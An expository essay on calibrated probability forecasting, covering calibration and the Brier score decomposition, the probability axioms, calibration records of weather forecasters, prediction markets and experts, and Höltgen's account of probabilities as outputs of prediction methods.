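# Why calibrated forecasting works: induction, exchangeability and the probability calculus

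## Probability forecasts, calibration and what needs explaining

A probability forecast assigns a number to an event whose outcome the forecaster does not yet know. For example, a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain in Denver today, or a doctor tells a patient with a certain gene mutation that her risk of breast cancer is 87%. Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the event can be in the past, as long as its outcome was not available when the number was produced. One can therefore forecast yesterday's rain in a town whose records one has not seen.

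A single forecast between 0% and 100% is hard to mark right or wrong. *Calibration* (van Fraassen, 1983) describes a meteorologist who announces an 80% chance of rain. She may look proud if it rains, but she need not look ashamed if it stays dry, because her forecast allowed for a dry day. A year of her forecasts, however, can be checked against the weather. Forecasters call them calibrated if it rained on about 80% of the days to which she gave an 80% chance, on about 30% of the days to which she gave 30%, and so on. Experienced weather forecasters achieve this fairly well, and it is not obvious why they can, since they use only a handful of measurements that leave out nearly everything about the state of the atmosphere.

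### Calibration on a set and at each level

Write 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for an event that does not. Take n forecasts p₁, …, pₙ with outcomes y₁, …, yₙ. In Höltgen's definition the forecasts are calibrated on that set of events when

p₁ + … + pₙ = y₁ + … + yₙ.

The right-hand side is the number of events that occurred. Someone who knew that her forecasts were calibrated on a set of events would therefore know how many of them would happen, but not which ones. That is enough for some purposes. For example, a gambler who wins the same amount on every successful bet can work out what to stake from the number of wins alone.

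The calibration error on a set of forecasts is the average of forecast minus outcome. It is zero when the forecasts are calibrated, positive when they ran too high, and negative when they ran too low. In practice the error only needs to be small, because zero can be impossible. For example, seven forecasts of 50% add up to 3.5, but the number of events that happen must be a whole number.

Adding up forecasts over a whole set lets errors cancel. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100, and a forecaster says 0% on every rainy day and 100% on every dry one. The forecasts add up to 50, the number of rainy days, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on the full set despite being as wrong as possible every day. Most writers on forecasting therefore use "calibration" to mean something stricter, calibration at each level, which requires the forecasts to be calibrated separately on all the events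 given a 10% chance, all those given a 20% chance, and so on. This forecaster fails that test because it rained on all of the 0% days.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Dawid lets calibration be tested on almost any set of days, such as all Mondays or all days that follow a rainy one, by comparing the average forecast on those days with the proportion on which it rained. Whoever picks the set must decide whether to include a day before seeing that day's weather, because otherwise they could pick only the dry days and make even a good forecaster look bad. A forecaster is therefore calibrated only with respect to a stated set of days, and good results on one set don't guarantee good results on another.

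### A worked example

Over 100 days, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 50 days, and it rains on 40 of them. She gives a 20% chance on the other 50, and it rains on 10. Her 80% forecasts add up to 40 and her 20% forecasts add up to 10, so she is calibrated at each level. A colleague says 50% on every one of those days. His forecasts add up to 50 and it rained on 50 days, so he is also calibrated at the only level he uses.

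He achieves calibration by always quoting the base rate, which is the share of all cases in a class in which the event occurs, here 50 rainy days in 100. His forecasts lack sharpness because they never depart from the base rate, so they don't distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely.

The difference matters to anyone who has to act on the forecasts, as Höltgen shows with an example about umbrellas. In the example, being caught in the rain without an umbrella causes 3 units of annoyance, carrying one on a dry day causes 1, and the other two combinations cause none. If the chance of rain is p, the expected annoyance is 1 − p with an umbrella and 3p without one, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 25%. Over the 100 days, someone who follows the 80/20 forecaster carries an umbrella on the 80% days, needlessly on 10 of them, and leaves it at home on the 20% days,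 getting wet on 10. The total annoyance is 10 + 30 = 40. Someone who follows the 50% forecaster carries an umbrella every day, needlessly on 50 of them, for a total of 50.

Because the forecasts were calibrated, both listeners could have calculated their totals beforehand from the forecasts alone (50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.6 = 40 for one, 100 × 0.5 = 50 for the other). The listener with the total of 40 saves 10 because their forecasts are sharper.

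### The Brier score and its parts

To compare forecasters with a single number, meteorologists commonly use the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × [(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²].

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. For the 80/20 forecaster, each of the 40 rainy days at 80% contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and each of the 10 dry ones contributes 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 1.6 + 6.4 = 8. By symmetry, the 20% days contribute another 8, so her score is 16/100 = 0.16. The 50% forecaster is off by 0.5 every day, so his score is 0.5² = 0.25.

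Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they believed. Squaring the errors achieves this. A forecaster who believes that rain has probability q but announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q) and is smallest when p equals q. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so its score runs from 0 to 2, and our two forecasters would get 0.32 and 0.50. The modern version for yes-or-no events is half of that.

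The score mixes two things, how well the numbers fit and how well the forecaster sorts the days, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. The simplest derivation is the one that Siegert gives in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. It needs a forecaster with something to correct, so bring in a third, who sorts the days exactly as the 80/20 forecaster does but is overconfident and says 90% and 10%. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.17. Now make two substitutions:

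- Replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on the days that received it. The 90% becomes 80%, the 10% becomes 20%, and the score falls to 0.16. The drop of 0.01 is the calibration term (meteorologists call it reliability), and it is zero for anyone calibrated at each level.
- Replace every forecast with the base rate of 50%. The score is now 0.25. This is the uncertainty term, and it depends only on the weather. The distance from here down to 0.16, which is 0.09, is the resolution, the improvement that comes from sorting the days.

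So the Brier score equals calibration term − resolution + uncertainty, here 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. One can also compute the parts directly. Let level k make up a share wₖ of all forecasts, let Pₖ be the forecast at that level and fₖ the frequency with which the event followed, and let b be the base rate. Then

calibration term = Σ wₖ(fₖ − Pₖ)²

resolution = Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b).

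For the 80/20 forecaster, resolution is ½ × 0.3² + ½ × 0.3² = 0.09. The table adds the backwards forecaster from earlier.

| Forecaster | Sum of forecasts (rainy days: 50) | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | 50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50% every day | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10%, same sorting | 50 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
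| 0% on rainy days, 100% on dry days | 50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

All four forecasters are calibrated on the full set, but only the first two are calibrated at each level. The backwards forecaster, in the last row, has the highest possible resolution because the days are sorted perfectly and only the labels are swapped. Anyone who noticed this could swap them back and have perfect forecasts. More generally, Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. If it rained on 40% of the days marked 70%, one can read every "70%" as "40%". Relabelling would not help the 50% forecaster, who gave every day the same probability.

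Sharpness and resolution are closely related, but sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas resolution also depends on what happened. The overconfident forecaster is sharper than the 80/20 forecaster but doesn't sort cases any better. When forecasts are calibrated at each level, this difference disappears, because each forecast equals the frequency that followed it and its distance from the base rate is real information. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery therefore set out the aim, in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), of making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to their being calibrated.

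What mainly needs explaining is how forecasts can be both calibrated and sharp. The 50% forecaster's success needs little explanation beyond the fact that the base rate held up, although he still had to get that rate from somewhere, presumably from earlier years. The 80/20 forecaster's success needs more, because the days she picked out as wet did differ from the days she picked out as dry, which is possible only if the weather has some pattern. Foster and Hart observe in *Calibeating* (2022) that if rain fell like the tosses of a fair coin, nobody's Brier score could stay below 0.25 in the long run. If rain usually came in spells of exactly two days, a forecaster who spotted this could do far better.

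### The probability axioms

The numbers in a set of forecasts also have to fit with one another. The standard rules are those that the Soviet mathematician A. N. Kolmogorov published in 1933. For a finite number of events there are three, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* states in essentially this form, with Γ standing for the event that includes every possible outcome:

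1. No probability is negative: p(A) ≥ 0.
2. Something is bound to happen, and it gets probability 1: p(Γ) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both occur, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities: p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B).

Mathematicians extend the third rule to infinite sums when there are infinitely many events. The three rules imply, for example, that a forecaster who gives "rain" a probability of 80% must give "no rain" 20%, because the two exclude each other and cover every case.

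It is easy to violate the probability calculus by accident. Van Fraassen imagines being asked in Toronto for the chance of any precipitation today. He looks it up in an almanac and finds one day in five. Then he is asked about snow, looks out of the window at a cold, overcast December sky, and says one in three. Each answer has a sensible source, but snow is a kind of precipitation, so it cannot be more likely than precipitation.

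One definition completes the apparatus. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A:

p(B | A) = p(A and B) / p(A), provided p(A) is not zero.

With a fair die, the probability of a two given that the number is even is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. A forecaster updates by conditional probability if, on learning that A has occurred, she changes her forecast for B to p(B | A). She is coherent if she obeys the axioms and updates this way when making successive forecasts.

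Coherence is a weak requirement. Infinitely many probability assignments to the faces of a die satisfy the axioms, and only one of them describes a fair die. A person could coherently give a six a probability of 90% on each roll of a fair die and be badly calibrated over many rolls.

### Explanation, justification and guarantee

"Why does calibrated forecasting work?" can mean at least three things, and people often shift from one to another. Suppose the 80/20 forecaster's hundred days are over. We might want to know why it rained on 40 of the 50 days when she forecast an 80% chance of rain. That means explaining something that has already happened, and the answer will consist of facts. Perhaps she measured air pressure, and low pressure does tend to bring rain. Perhaps she had noticed last year that her forecasts ran high and lowered them, or perhaps she was lucky.

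We might instead ask whether her record gives us any reason to expect rain on about 40 of the next 50 days that she marks 80%. This is a question of justification, which David Hume made difficult in the eighteenth century by arguing that no reasoning shows that what we have not observed must resemble what we have. A complete explanation of the past hundred days would not settle it, because the link between low pressure and rain might still fail next week.

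Another kind of explanation is a theorem, proved before any forecasts are made, that calibration follows from certain premises, either with certainty or with some probability. Such a guarantee is only as good as its premises. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses her probabilities partly at random can ensure that she is calibrated at each level in the long run, to within a small error and with high probability, whatever the weather does. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that such a strategy needs no knowledge of the process that produces the outcomes, so calibration alone cannot distinguish an expert from someone using an uninformative procedure.

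A judgment can also be justified without any guarantee that it will succeed. Van Fraassen distinguishes whether a judgment is reasonable from whether events vindicate it, and one should in principle be able to settle whether it is reasonable when it is made. For example, going to a well-reviewed play can be a sensible decision even if the evening turns out to be dull.

Philosophers and statisticians explain past calibration mostly by features of the world. Makers of dice and roulette wheels build them so that each outcome comes up about equally often, many frequencies stay stable from year to year, and some relationships between what forecasters measure and what happens next persist. Another explanation is that forecasters correct themselves after running too high or too low. To justify expecting calibration to continue, Höltgen adapts an argument that the philosopher Donald Williams made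 in 1947. It holds that most large samples resemble the population they come from, so a long calibrated record is evidence about the cases outside it, provided we have reason to think the record is an unbiased sample. Another argument for the same conclusion starts from exchangeability, the judgment that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability, which lets past cases inform forecasts of future ones. Some guarantees of calibration rest on the probability axioms. The axioms let one derive calibrated forecasts for certain events from calibrated forecasts for related events. Dawid also proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, though her certainty does not ensure that she will be. Foster and Vohra's theorem assumes nothing about the weather, and it guarantees calibration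 but not sharpness.

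## How well calibrated forecasts are in weather, politics and other fields

Calibration varies widely between fields. In the late 1960s, the probabilities in US rain forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by about 3 to 5 percentage points on average. When people give a range they are 98% sure contains some number, such as the population of Brazil, the true value typically falls outside that range 20% to 50% of the time.

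Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping forecasts of nearly the same probability and plotting how often the events in each group happened against the forecast probability. The resulting plot is called a calibration curve. Luck alone produces some gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. If 50 independent events each have an 80% chance, the number that happen will typically differ from 40 by about 3, or 6 percentage points. For 1,000 such events the typical difference is just over 1 point, so researchers can detect small errors only in long records.

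### Weather

Meteorologists have attached degrees of confidence to their forecasts for more than a century. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, published results for 1,951 predictions that he had graded by how sure he was. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, report that 98.5% of the predictions he marked "almost certain" came true, against 78.7% of those he marked "doubtful". He could clearly tell his more reliable forecasts from his less reliable ones, but his grades weren't probabilities, so we can't say whether he was calibrated.

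Later forecasters used actual probabilities, with mixed results. In a 1951 study, eight Weather Bureau forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 forecasts of precipitation, and their probabilities were too high across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect the forecasters were hedging, because the public more readily forgives a forecast of rain that doesn't come than rain that wasn't forecast. Forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and in Seattle made the same error over 7,188 forecasts.

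In a year of precipitation forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, calibration depended on how precipitation was defined. It was unclear whether the forecasters counted a trace, which is less than a hundredth of an inch. If they did, their 3,174 six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated, but their 2,936 twelve-hour forecasts were too low. If they didn't, the twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated and the six-hour forecasts were too high.

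The largest of these early records is also the most favourable. Between April 1967 and March 1968, the Weather Bureau collected precipitation forecasts from sites across the country. Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce calibration curves from these data, each based on more than 16,800 forecasts. The forecast probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points for the first period after the forecast and 5 for the third. The forecasters also gave fewer high probabilities for the later periods, so those forecasts were less sharp. The meteorologist Allan Murphy thought these forecasters did better than the earlier ones because they had more practice with probabilities and because the forecasts were part of their job, whereas some earlier data came from experiments.

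Later writers usually cite Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), which covers routine forecasts and experiments in the United States. Murphy and Winkler conclude that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. Dawid reads the study as showing that experienced forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated, although he also remarks that good calibration, as far as a finite record can show it, is rare in practice.

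Calibration gets worse as forecasters look further ahead. Bickel, Floehr and Kim describe an analysis of about 169,000 rain probabilities that The Weather Channel issued for 42 US locations between 2004 and 2006. The forecasts were relatively well calibrated up to three days ahead and less reliable beyond that, partly because of company policies such as avoiding forecasts of 50%.

Seasonal forecasts can fail badly. The US Climate Prediction Center issues seasonal outlooks months in advance. Wilks found, in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, that these outlooks leaned strongly towards cool and dry conditions. The centre defined normal weather by the years 1961–90, and 1995 to 1998 were warmer and wetter than that.

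The newest figures come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treats the share of runs with rain as the probability of rain. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports a 10% reduction in the errors of these multiple-run forecasts for temperature and wind speed near the ground. The skill of precipitation forecasts rose by 0.5% to 1%, and forecasting three and four weeks ahead remains very hard. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they can't be used to tell whether calibration improved. ECMWF also publishes calibration curves, which it computes by running its model on past dates. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* advises users to check the model's past record before relying on a forecast, especially a monthly or seasonal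 one.

### Politics and the economy

Political forecasts are harder to test because each question is different and answers come slowly. The best-known test is a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran for five years. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues report that 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in the first two years. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. According to Resources, a magazine about environmental and economic policy, Tetlock's group drew on more than 3,000 people and named the top 2% "superforecasters".

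*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) cites the project as evidence that well-organised teams can be strongly calibrated. An analyst can improve a group's underconfident forecasts by moving them away from 50%. Averages of many people's forecasts often need this adjustment, because each person knows only part of the evidence and stays cautious.

Much larger records now come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event occurs and nothing if it doesn't. Traders and journalists commonly read a price of 62 cents as a 62% probability. To see whether that is justified, Le analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. He fitted this equation to the price p and the actual probability q that the event occurs:

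log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p)).

The logarithms are of the odds, so 50% becomes 0 and probabilities near 0% or 100% become large negative or positive numbers. A perfectly calibrated market has a = 0 and b = 1. When a is near 0, a slope b above 1 means that prices are underconfident, or too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. Here are some of his slopes for Kalshi:

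| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days before | 1 week to 1 month before | Over 1 month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Sports prices are close to calibrated in the last two days before the event. Political prices are too close to 50 cents at almost all times before the event, and Le found the same on Polymarket. By his calculation, a political contract that costs 70 cents a week before the result has about an 83% chance of paying out. As a check, he also fitted rising curves without assuming a particular formula. On Kalshi, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather.

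These numbers are less certain than the total of 353 million trades suggests, because trades on the same election share a single outcome. A thousand of them provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests of calibration. Le estimates that roughly half of the raw variation in slopes is noise. He left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so the results don't cover near-certainties.

Weather is one of the worst subjects in the table, which is surprising given how well professional forecasters predict it. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites research that also found an especially large bias in Polymarket's weather contracts. Many of these contracts are bets on which narrow band the day's highest temperature will fall in. The paper warns that combining cheap contracts on unlikely bands with expensive ones on likely bands can hide errors in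 opposite directions.

A market can also be accurate without being well calibrated. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which accuracy was highest for elections and economic indicators and lower for sports, whereas Le found better calibration in sports. Both findings can be true if political traders are good at telling likely events from unlikely ones but set prices too near 50%. A working paper covered by Fortune (2026) found Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment about as accurate as Bloomberg's consensus forecasts. This comparison measures the size of the errors, not whether the stated probabilities were right.

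In August 2026 an underdog won a race in Wisconsin after Kalshi's traders had given the favourite a 95% chance. The company's founders replied that a 5% chance is not 0% (Fortune, 2026). That is true, but they could say the same after any single miss. Only the results of many such forecasts could show whether they are calibrated.

### Overconfidence

Most people who have never practised giving probabilities are overconfident. In a typical experiment, participants choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and say how likely they are to be right, from 50% to 100%. In 1973, Hazard and Peterson gave 50 such questions to 40 members of the armed forces studying at the Defense Intelligence School. One question was whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. Lichtenstein repeated the test with 19 employees of her research institute, and Phillips and Wright put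 different questions to British undergraduates. All three groups were very overconfident, and their calibration curves were very similar.

One reason to be careful with these results is that the experimenter chooses the questions. If a short test contains several misleading questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, even a sensible person will look overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore recommend using many questions.

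Random error can also cause miscalibration. If someone's stated probabilities vary randomly around what she really thinks, her 95% answers will include some that she would have put at 85% on another day. Fewer than 95% of them will therefore be right, even if she has no general tendency to be too sure. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude from the literature that random error accounts for much of the miscalibration in these studies, but not all of it.

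Calibration also depends on the difficulty of the task. In 1962 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked undergraduates, trainee clinical psychologists and experienced ones to judge from 200 personality-test profiles whether each patient was in hospital for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. All three groups were generally overconfident. The undergraduates were right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, however, participants were slightly underconfident, as they were right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. In an updated review from 1981, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips list it as a general finding that overconfidence increases with difficulty.

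People do even worse when they have to give a range for an unknown quantity. Researchers often ask for a low value that the truth has only a 1% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has only a 1% chance of exceeding. The truth should lie outside this range 2% of the time, but in most studies it does so 20% to 50% of the time.

Professionals make the same mistake in their own fields. Many organisations that consult experts on risks such as volcanic eruptions or nuclear accidents use the classical model, a procedure that first tests each expert on about ten questions from their field whose answers are known or soon will be. The experts give a 90% range and a middle value for each answer. In 33 such studies since 2006, 320 experts took the test. For 227 of them, a perfectly calibrated person would have had less than a 5% chance of doing at least as badly. If all 320 had been calibrated,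 we would expect only about 16 such results. At least one expert had an acceptable result in 25 of the 33 studies, although passing a test of about ten questions is only weak evidence of good calibration. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) has since extended the data to 530 experts and 580 questions.

Sandy Campbell and Don Moore found that participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey of economists, were on average 53% confident in their forecasts but correct only 23% of the time.

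Large projects usually come with a single estimated cost instead of a range, but we can still check whether the estimates are too low as often as they are too high. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than planned, and actual costs were 28% above the estimates on average. This may not be overconfidence, because the researchers argued that planners deliberately understated costs to get projects approved. If so, we can learn little from the estimates about what the planners believed.

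### Machine-learned forecasts

Computer models that learn from data can be overconfident too. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues studied neural networks that assign a probability to each possible label for an image or a text. They found that modern networks gave probabilities that were too high, although an older, smaller network had been well calibrated. Dividing a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities removed most of the error. They chose that number using examples the network had not trained on. For a yes-or-no question, this division amounts to using Le's equation with a = 0 and a slope below 1. It lowers the probability of the network's top-ranked answer without changing which answer ranks first.

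Weather services now use machine-learned forecasts every day. ECMWF put such a model into operation in February 2025, and in July 2025 it added a version that produces 51 alternative forecasts, from which users can estimate probabilities. ECMWF compares this version with its physics-based model using a score that extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. For every possible temperature threshold, the score squares the difference between the forecast probability that the temperature will be below the threshold and the outcome (1 if it was, 0 if it wasn't), then adds up the results. Like the Brier score, it doesn't measure calibration alone.

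### The conditions that go with good calibration

Wright and colleagues list several groups with good records besides weather forecasters, including bridge players and forecasters of horse races and of interest rates. Clinical psychologists and judges of maize did badly. Wright and colleagues suggest that good calibration depends on whether the task can be learned, which requires useful background data and prompt news of the outcome. They add that forecasters need to know their subject and be comfortable expressing uncertainty in the form requested. In one study, for example, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds.

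The outcome must also be independent of what the forecaster does. Wright and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, in which a busy waiter gives worse service to the customers he expects to tip badly. Those customers then tip badly, and the waiter concludes that he guessed right. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because forecasting rain doesn't cause rain.

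Weather forecasters have nearly every advantage at once. They make the same kind of forecast every day, learn the result quickly, study a process that obeys stable physical laws, use computer models, and hear complaints from users. Their success therefore doesn't show which of these conditions matters most, and studies that change only one condition are more informative.

In one such study, from 1958, Adams and Adams asked people to judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. After each of five daily sessions, 14 participants saw how well calibrated they had been, and their average calibration error fell by 48% between the first day and the last. Six others saw only a tally of their answers, and their error rose by 36%. Adams and Adams later trained eight people on other tasks for four days. On the fifth day, these people were better calibrated at the word task than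 eight who had received no feedback. The groups were small, but the results suggest that feedback about calibration helps and that some of the benefit carries over to other tasks.

Frequent feedback doesn't guarantee good calibration, because people may not use it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, all produced by a very stable process, but Wagenaar and Keren found in 1986 that dealers were no better calibrated than other people about how often certain hands occur. They suggested that dealers have no reason to pay attention. Traders in the weather markets have money at stake and learn the result within days. Professionals forecast the same weather very well, but the traders' prices are still too extreme shortly before the result.

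The effect of looking further ahead is easier to isolate, because the Weather Bureau's forecasters did worse for later periods despite having the same training and experience. Explaining why political forecasts fail is much harder. Elections are rare, results take months or years to arrive, and voters and candidates change in the meantime, so the records can't show how much each of these contributes.

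## Forecasts as outputs of a method applied to a simplified description

Every forecaster leaves out most of what there is to know. Höltgen builds a general account of probability on this fact. He argues that every probability comes from a prediction method. The method combines a simplified description of the situation (the abstraction) with a model that turns the description into a number (the predictor). Höltgen's *Practical foundations for probability* (2024), an earlier version of the account, has the same structure but uses the term "representation" instead of "abstraction".

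In symbols, the predictor is a function p of an abstraction x and an event A:

forecast = p(x, A).

The abstraction is one of a set of possible descriptions, such as all combinations of temperature and pressure readings. The event belongs to a collection that also contains the opposite of every event in it and every combination of those events using "and" or "or". For rain, the collection has four members: rain, no rain, "rain or no rain", which is certain, and "rain and no rain", which is impossible. Under the axioms, the forecast for rain determines the forecasts for the other three.

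Two forecasters can disagree because they describe the situation differently, or because they put the same description into different models. They may also mean different things by "rain", as in the Hartford forecasts. Höltgen treats the definition of the event and the method as separate choices, although the available methods can influence which events people decide to forecast.

### Rain, dice and a medical risk

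In a rain forecast, the measurements are the abstraction and the predictor is a computer model, though it could also be a table of past frequencies or a person. If the measurements are fine enough, no combination of readings occurs twice, so the forecast cannot be the frequency of rain on past days with the same readings.

Dice forecasts also need a prediction method, though this is less obvious. Höltgen imagines a casino with a new game that uses an 8-sided and a 20-sided die. A customer assumes that both dice are symmetrical, since it is an official casino, and ignores the croupier's name and the surface of the table. Her abstraction assigns a probability of 1/8 to each face of one die and 1/20 to each face of the other. Her predictor is ordinary combinatorics. Two of the 160 equally likely pairs add up to 3, so her forecast for that total is 2/160, or 1.25%. If she suspected a loaded die,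 she could put different probabilities into the same predictor.

The third case is the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actress Angelina Jolie. The number presumably came from statistics on women with her gene mutation. If so, the doctors' abstraction was "a woman with this mutation" and their predictor was a look-up table. Another doctor might have added her age or family history and got a different number. Höltgen thinks Jolie was entitled to call 87% her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on a model and was not a property discovered in her body.

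### What a roulette device measured

*The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* (Thorp, 1998) describes a device that beat casino odds, which look like the best candidates for probabilities that don't depend on anyone's model. Edward Thorp had the idea in 1955, and he and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had a final version working in June 1961. It was an analogue computer the size of a cigarette packet.

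The device based its predictions on the ball's motion. According to MIT's *Ed Thorp*, Shannon watched the ball and recorded its position by pressing a switch with his big toe. Thorp sat at the table as if he didn't know Shannon, heard the predictions through an earpiece and placed the bets. They could expect to gain 44% of their stakes by betting on the eighth of the wheel that the device predicted as most likely.

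An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, and a winning bet on a single number returns 36 times the stake. If every number comes up once in 38 spins (2.6% of the time), the player loses about 5% of her stakes on average. To gain 44%, she needs to bet on numbers that come up about 4% of the time (36 × 0.04 = 1.44).

Thorp reports that the device's predictions in Las Vegas that summer were as good as those in the laboratory, but that a minor hardware problem put off any sustained, serious betting. Höltgen's claim that Thorp and Shannon successfully used the device in casinos is therefore a little too strong.

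On the same spin, an ordinary player could give number 17 a 2.6% chance while Thorp, who had measurements from the device, gave it 4%. Both could be calibrated, the ordinary player over all spins and Thorp over the spins on which the device favoured 17.

Höltgen acknowledges in a footnote to the 2024 version that the device needed a moving ball, so the story doesn't show that anyone could beat 1 in 38 before the croupier starts the spin. A believer in objective chances could therefore reply that the chance itself changed once the ball was moving. But she would have to say that the ordinary players were wrong about the chance on nearly every spin, even though their forecasts matched the frequencies over the whole evening.

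### Frequencies, propensities and degrees of belief

Höltgen's account shares something with each of the main philosophical views of probability. Finite frequentists define an event's probability as the share of cases in some actual class in which it occurs. If n events all receive the forecast p, calibration requires that np of them occur, so p must equal the frequency. Höltgen treats this equation as a test that forecasts can pass or fail, whereas for finite frequentists it is true by definition. He can therefore call an 80% forecast a probability even if it turns out to be badly calibrated. Other frequentists define probability as the frequency that would emerge if the trials went on for ever, but no finite record can contradict a claim about that frequency.

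Karl Popper proposed in 1959 that probabilities are propensities, physical tendencies of a set-up that appear when someone repeats the same conditions. Höltgen points out that such repetitions ignore background conditions. Two throws of a die are never exactly alike, so calling them repetitions is already an abstraction.

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Höltgen agrees that people construct probabilities and that there are no true probabilities to find. But he denies that probability needs a believer, because a simple machine could take measurements, compute a forecast and act on it. He also emphasizes calibration, which depends on what happens in the world, where Bayesians emphasize coherence.

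The account is hardest to defend in quantum physics. Nobody knows of a measurement that would predict the decay of a radioactive atom better than its half-life does, so Thorp's device has no known counterpart there. Höltgen replies that some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic and fit the evidence equally well. He adds that even if true quantum chances exist, nobody could calculate them for a coin toss, and people forecast coin tosses successfully without them. The second reply is stronger because it shows that everyday forecasting doesn't need probabilities that are independent of a model, though it leaves open whether such probabilities exist.

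### What calibrated forecasts let a person work out

Höltgen argues that people have reason to act on a probability even if it is only the output of a method, because calibrated forecasts let them calculate in advance how well a policy will turn out.

Suppose someone makes n decisions, each involving an event with forecast pᵢ and outcome yᵢ. Let uᵢ(1) be her utility, a number for how much she values the result, if the event occurs, and let uᵢ(0) be her utility if it doesn't. The total utility she actually receives is

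Σ [yᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)uᵢ(0)].

The sum of her expected utilities is the same expression with forecasts in place of outcomes:

Σ [pᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ(0)].

The two totals are equal if her forecasts are calibrated on sets of equal utility. That is, the forecasts for all events with the same value of uᵢ(1) add up to the number of those events that occur, and the same holds for events with the same value of uᵢ(0).

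To prove it, subtract the second total from the first, which leaves

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)uᵢ(1) − Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)uᵢ(0).

We can group the terms of the first sum by their value of uᵢ(1). Each group then adds up to that value times the difference between the number of events that occurred and the sum of the forecasts. This difference is zero in every group, so the first sum is zero. The second sum is zero for the same reason.

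Höltgen calls the technical details almost trivial, but the result supports the standard advice to maximise expected utility. If the condition holds for each of two policies, the one with the higher expected total will also bring the higher actual total. Only someone who cares about the total has this reason to follow the advice. A person who cared only about avoiding the worst possible outcome, for example, would choose differently.

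Utilities in a group don't have to be exactly equal either. If they differ by at most δ within each group, and the forecasts are calibrated on each group, the average utility per decision is off by at most δ.

### The umbrella policy

The umbrella example from earlier becomes a case of this result once we write the annoyances as negative utilities:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| With umbrella | 0 | −1 |
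| Without umbrella | −3 | 0 |

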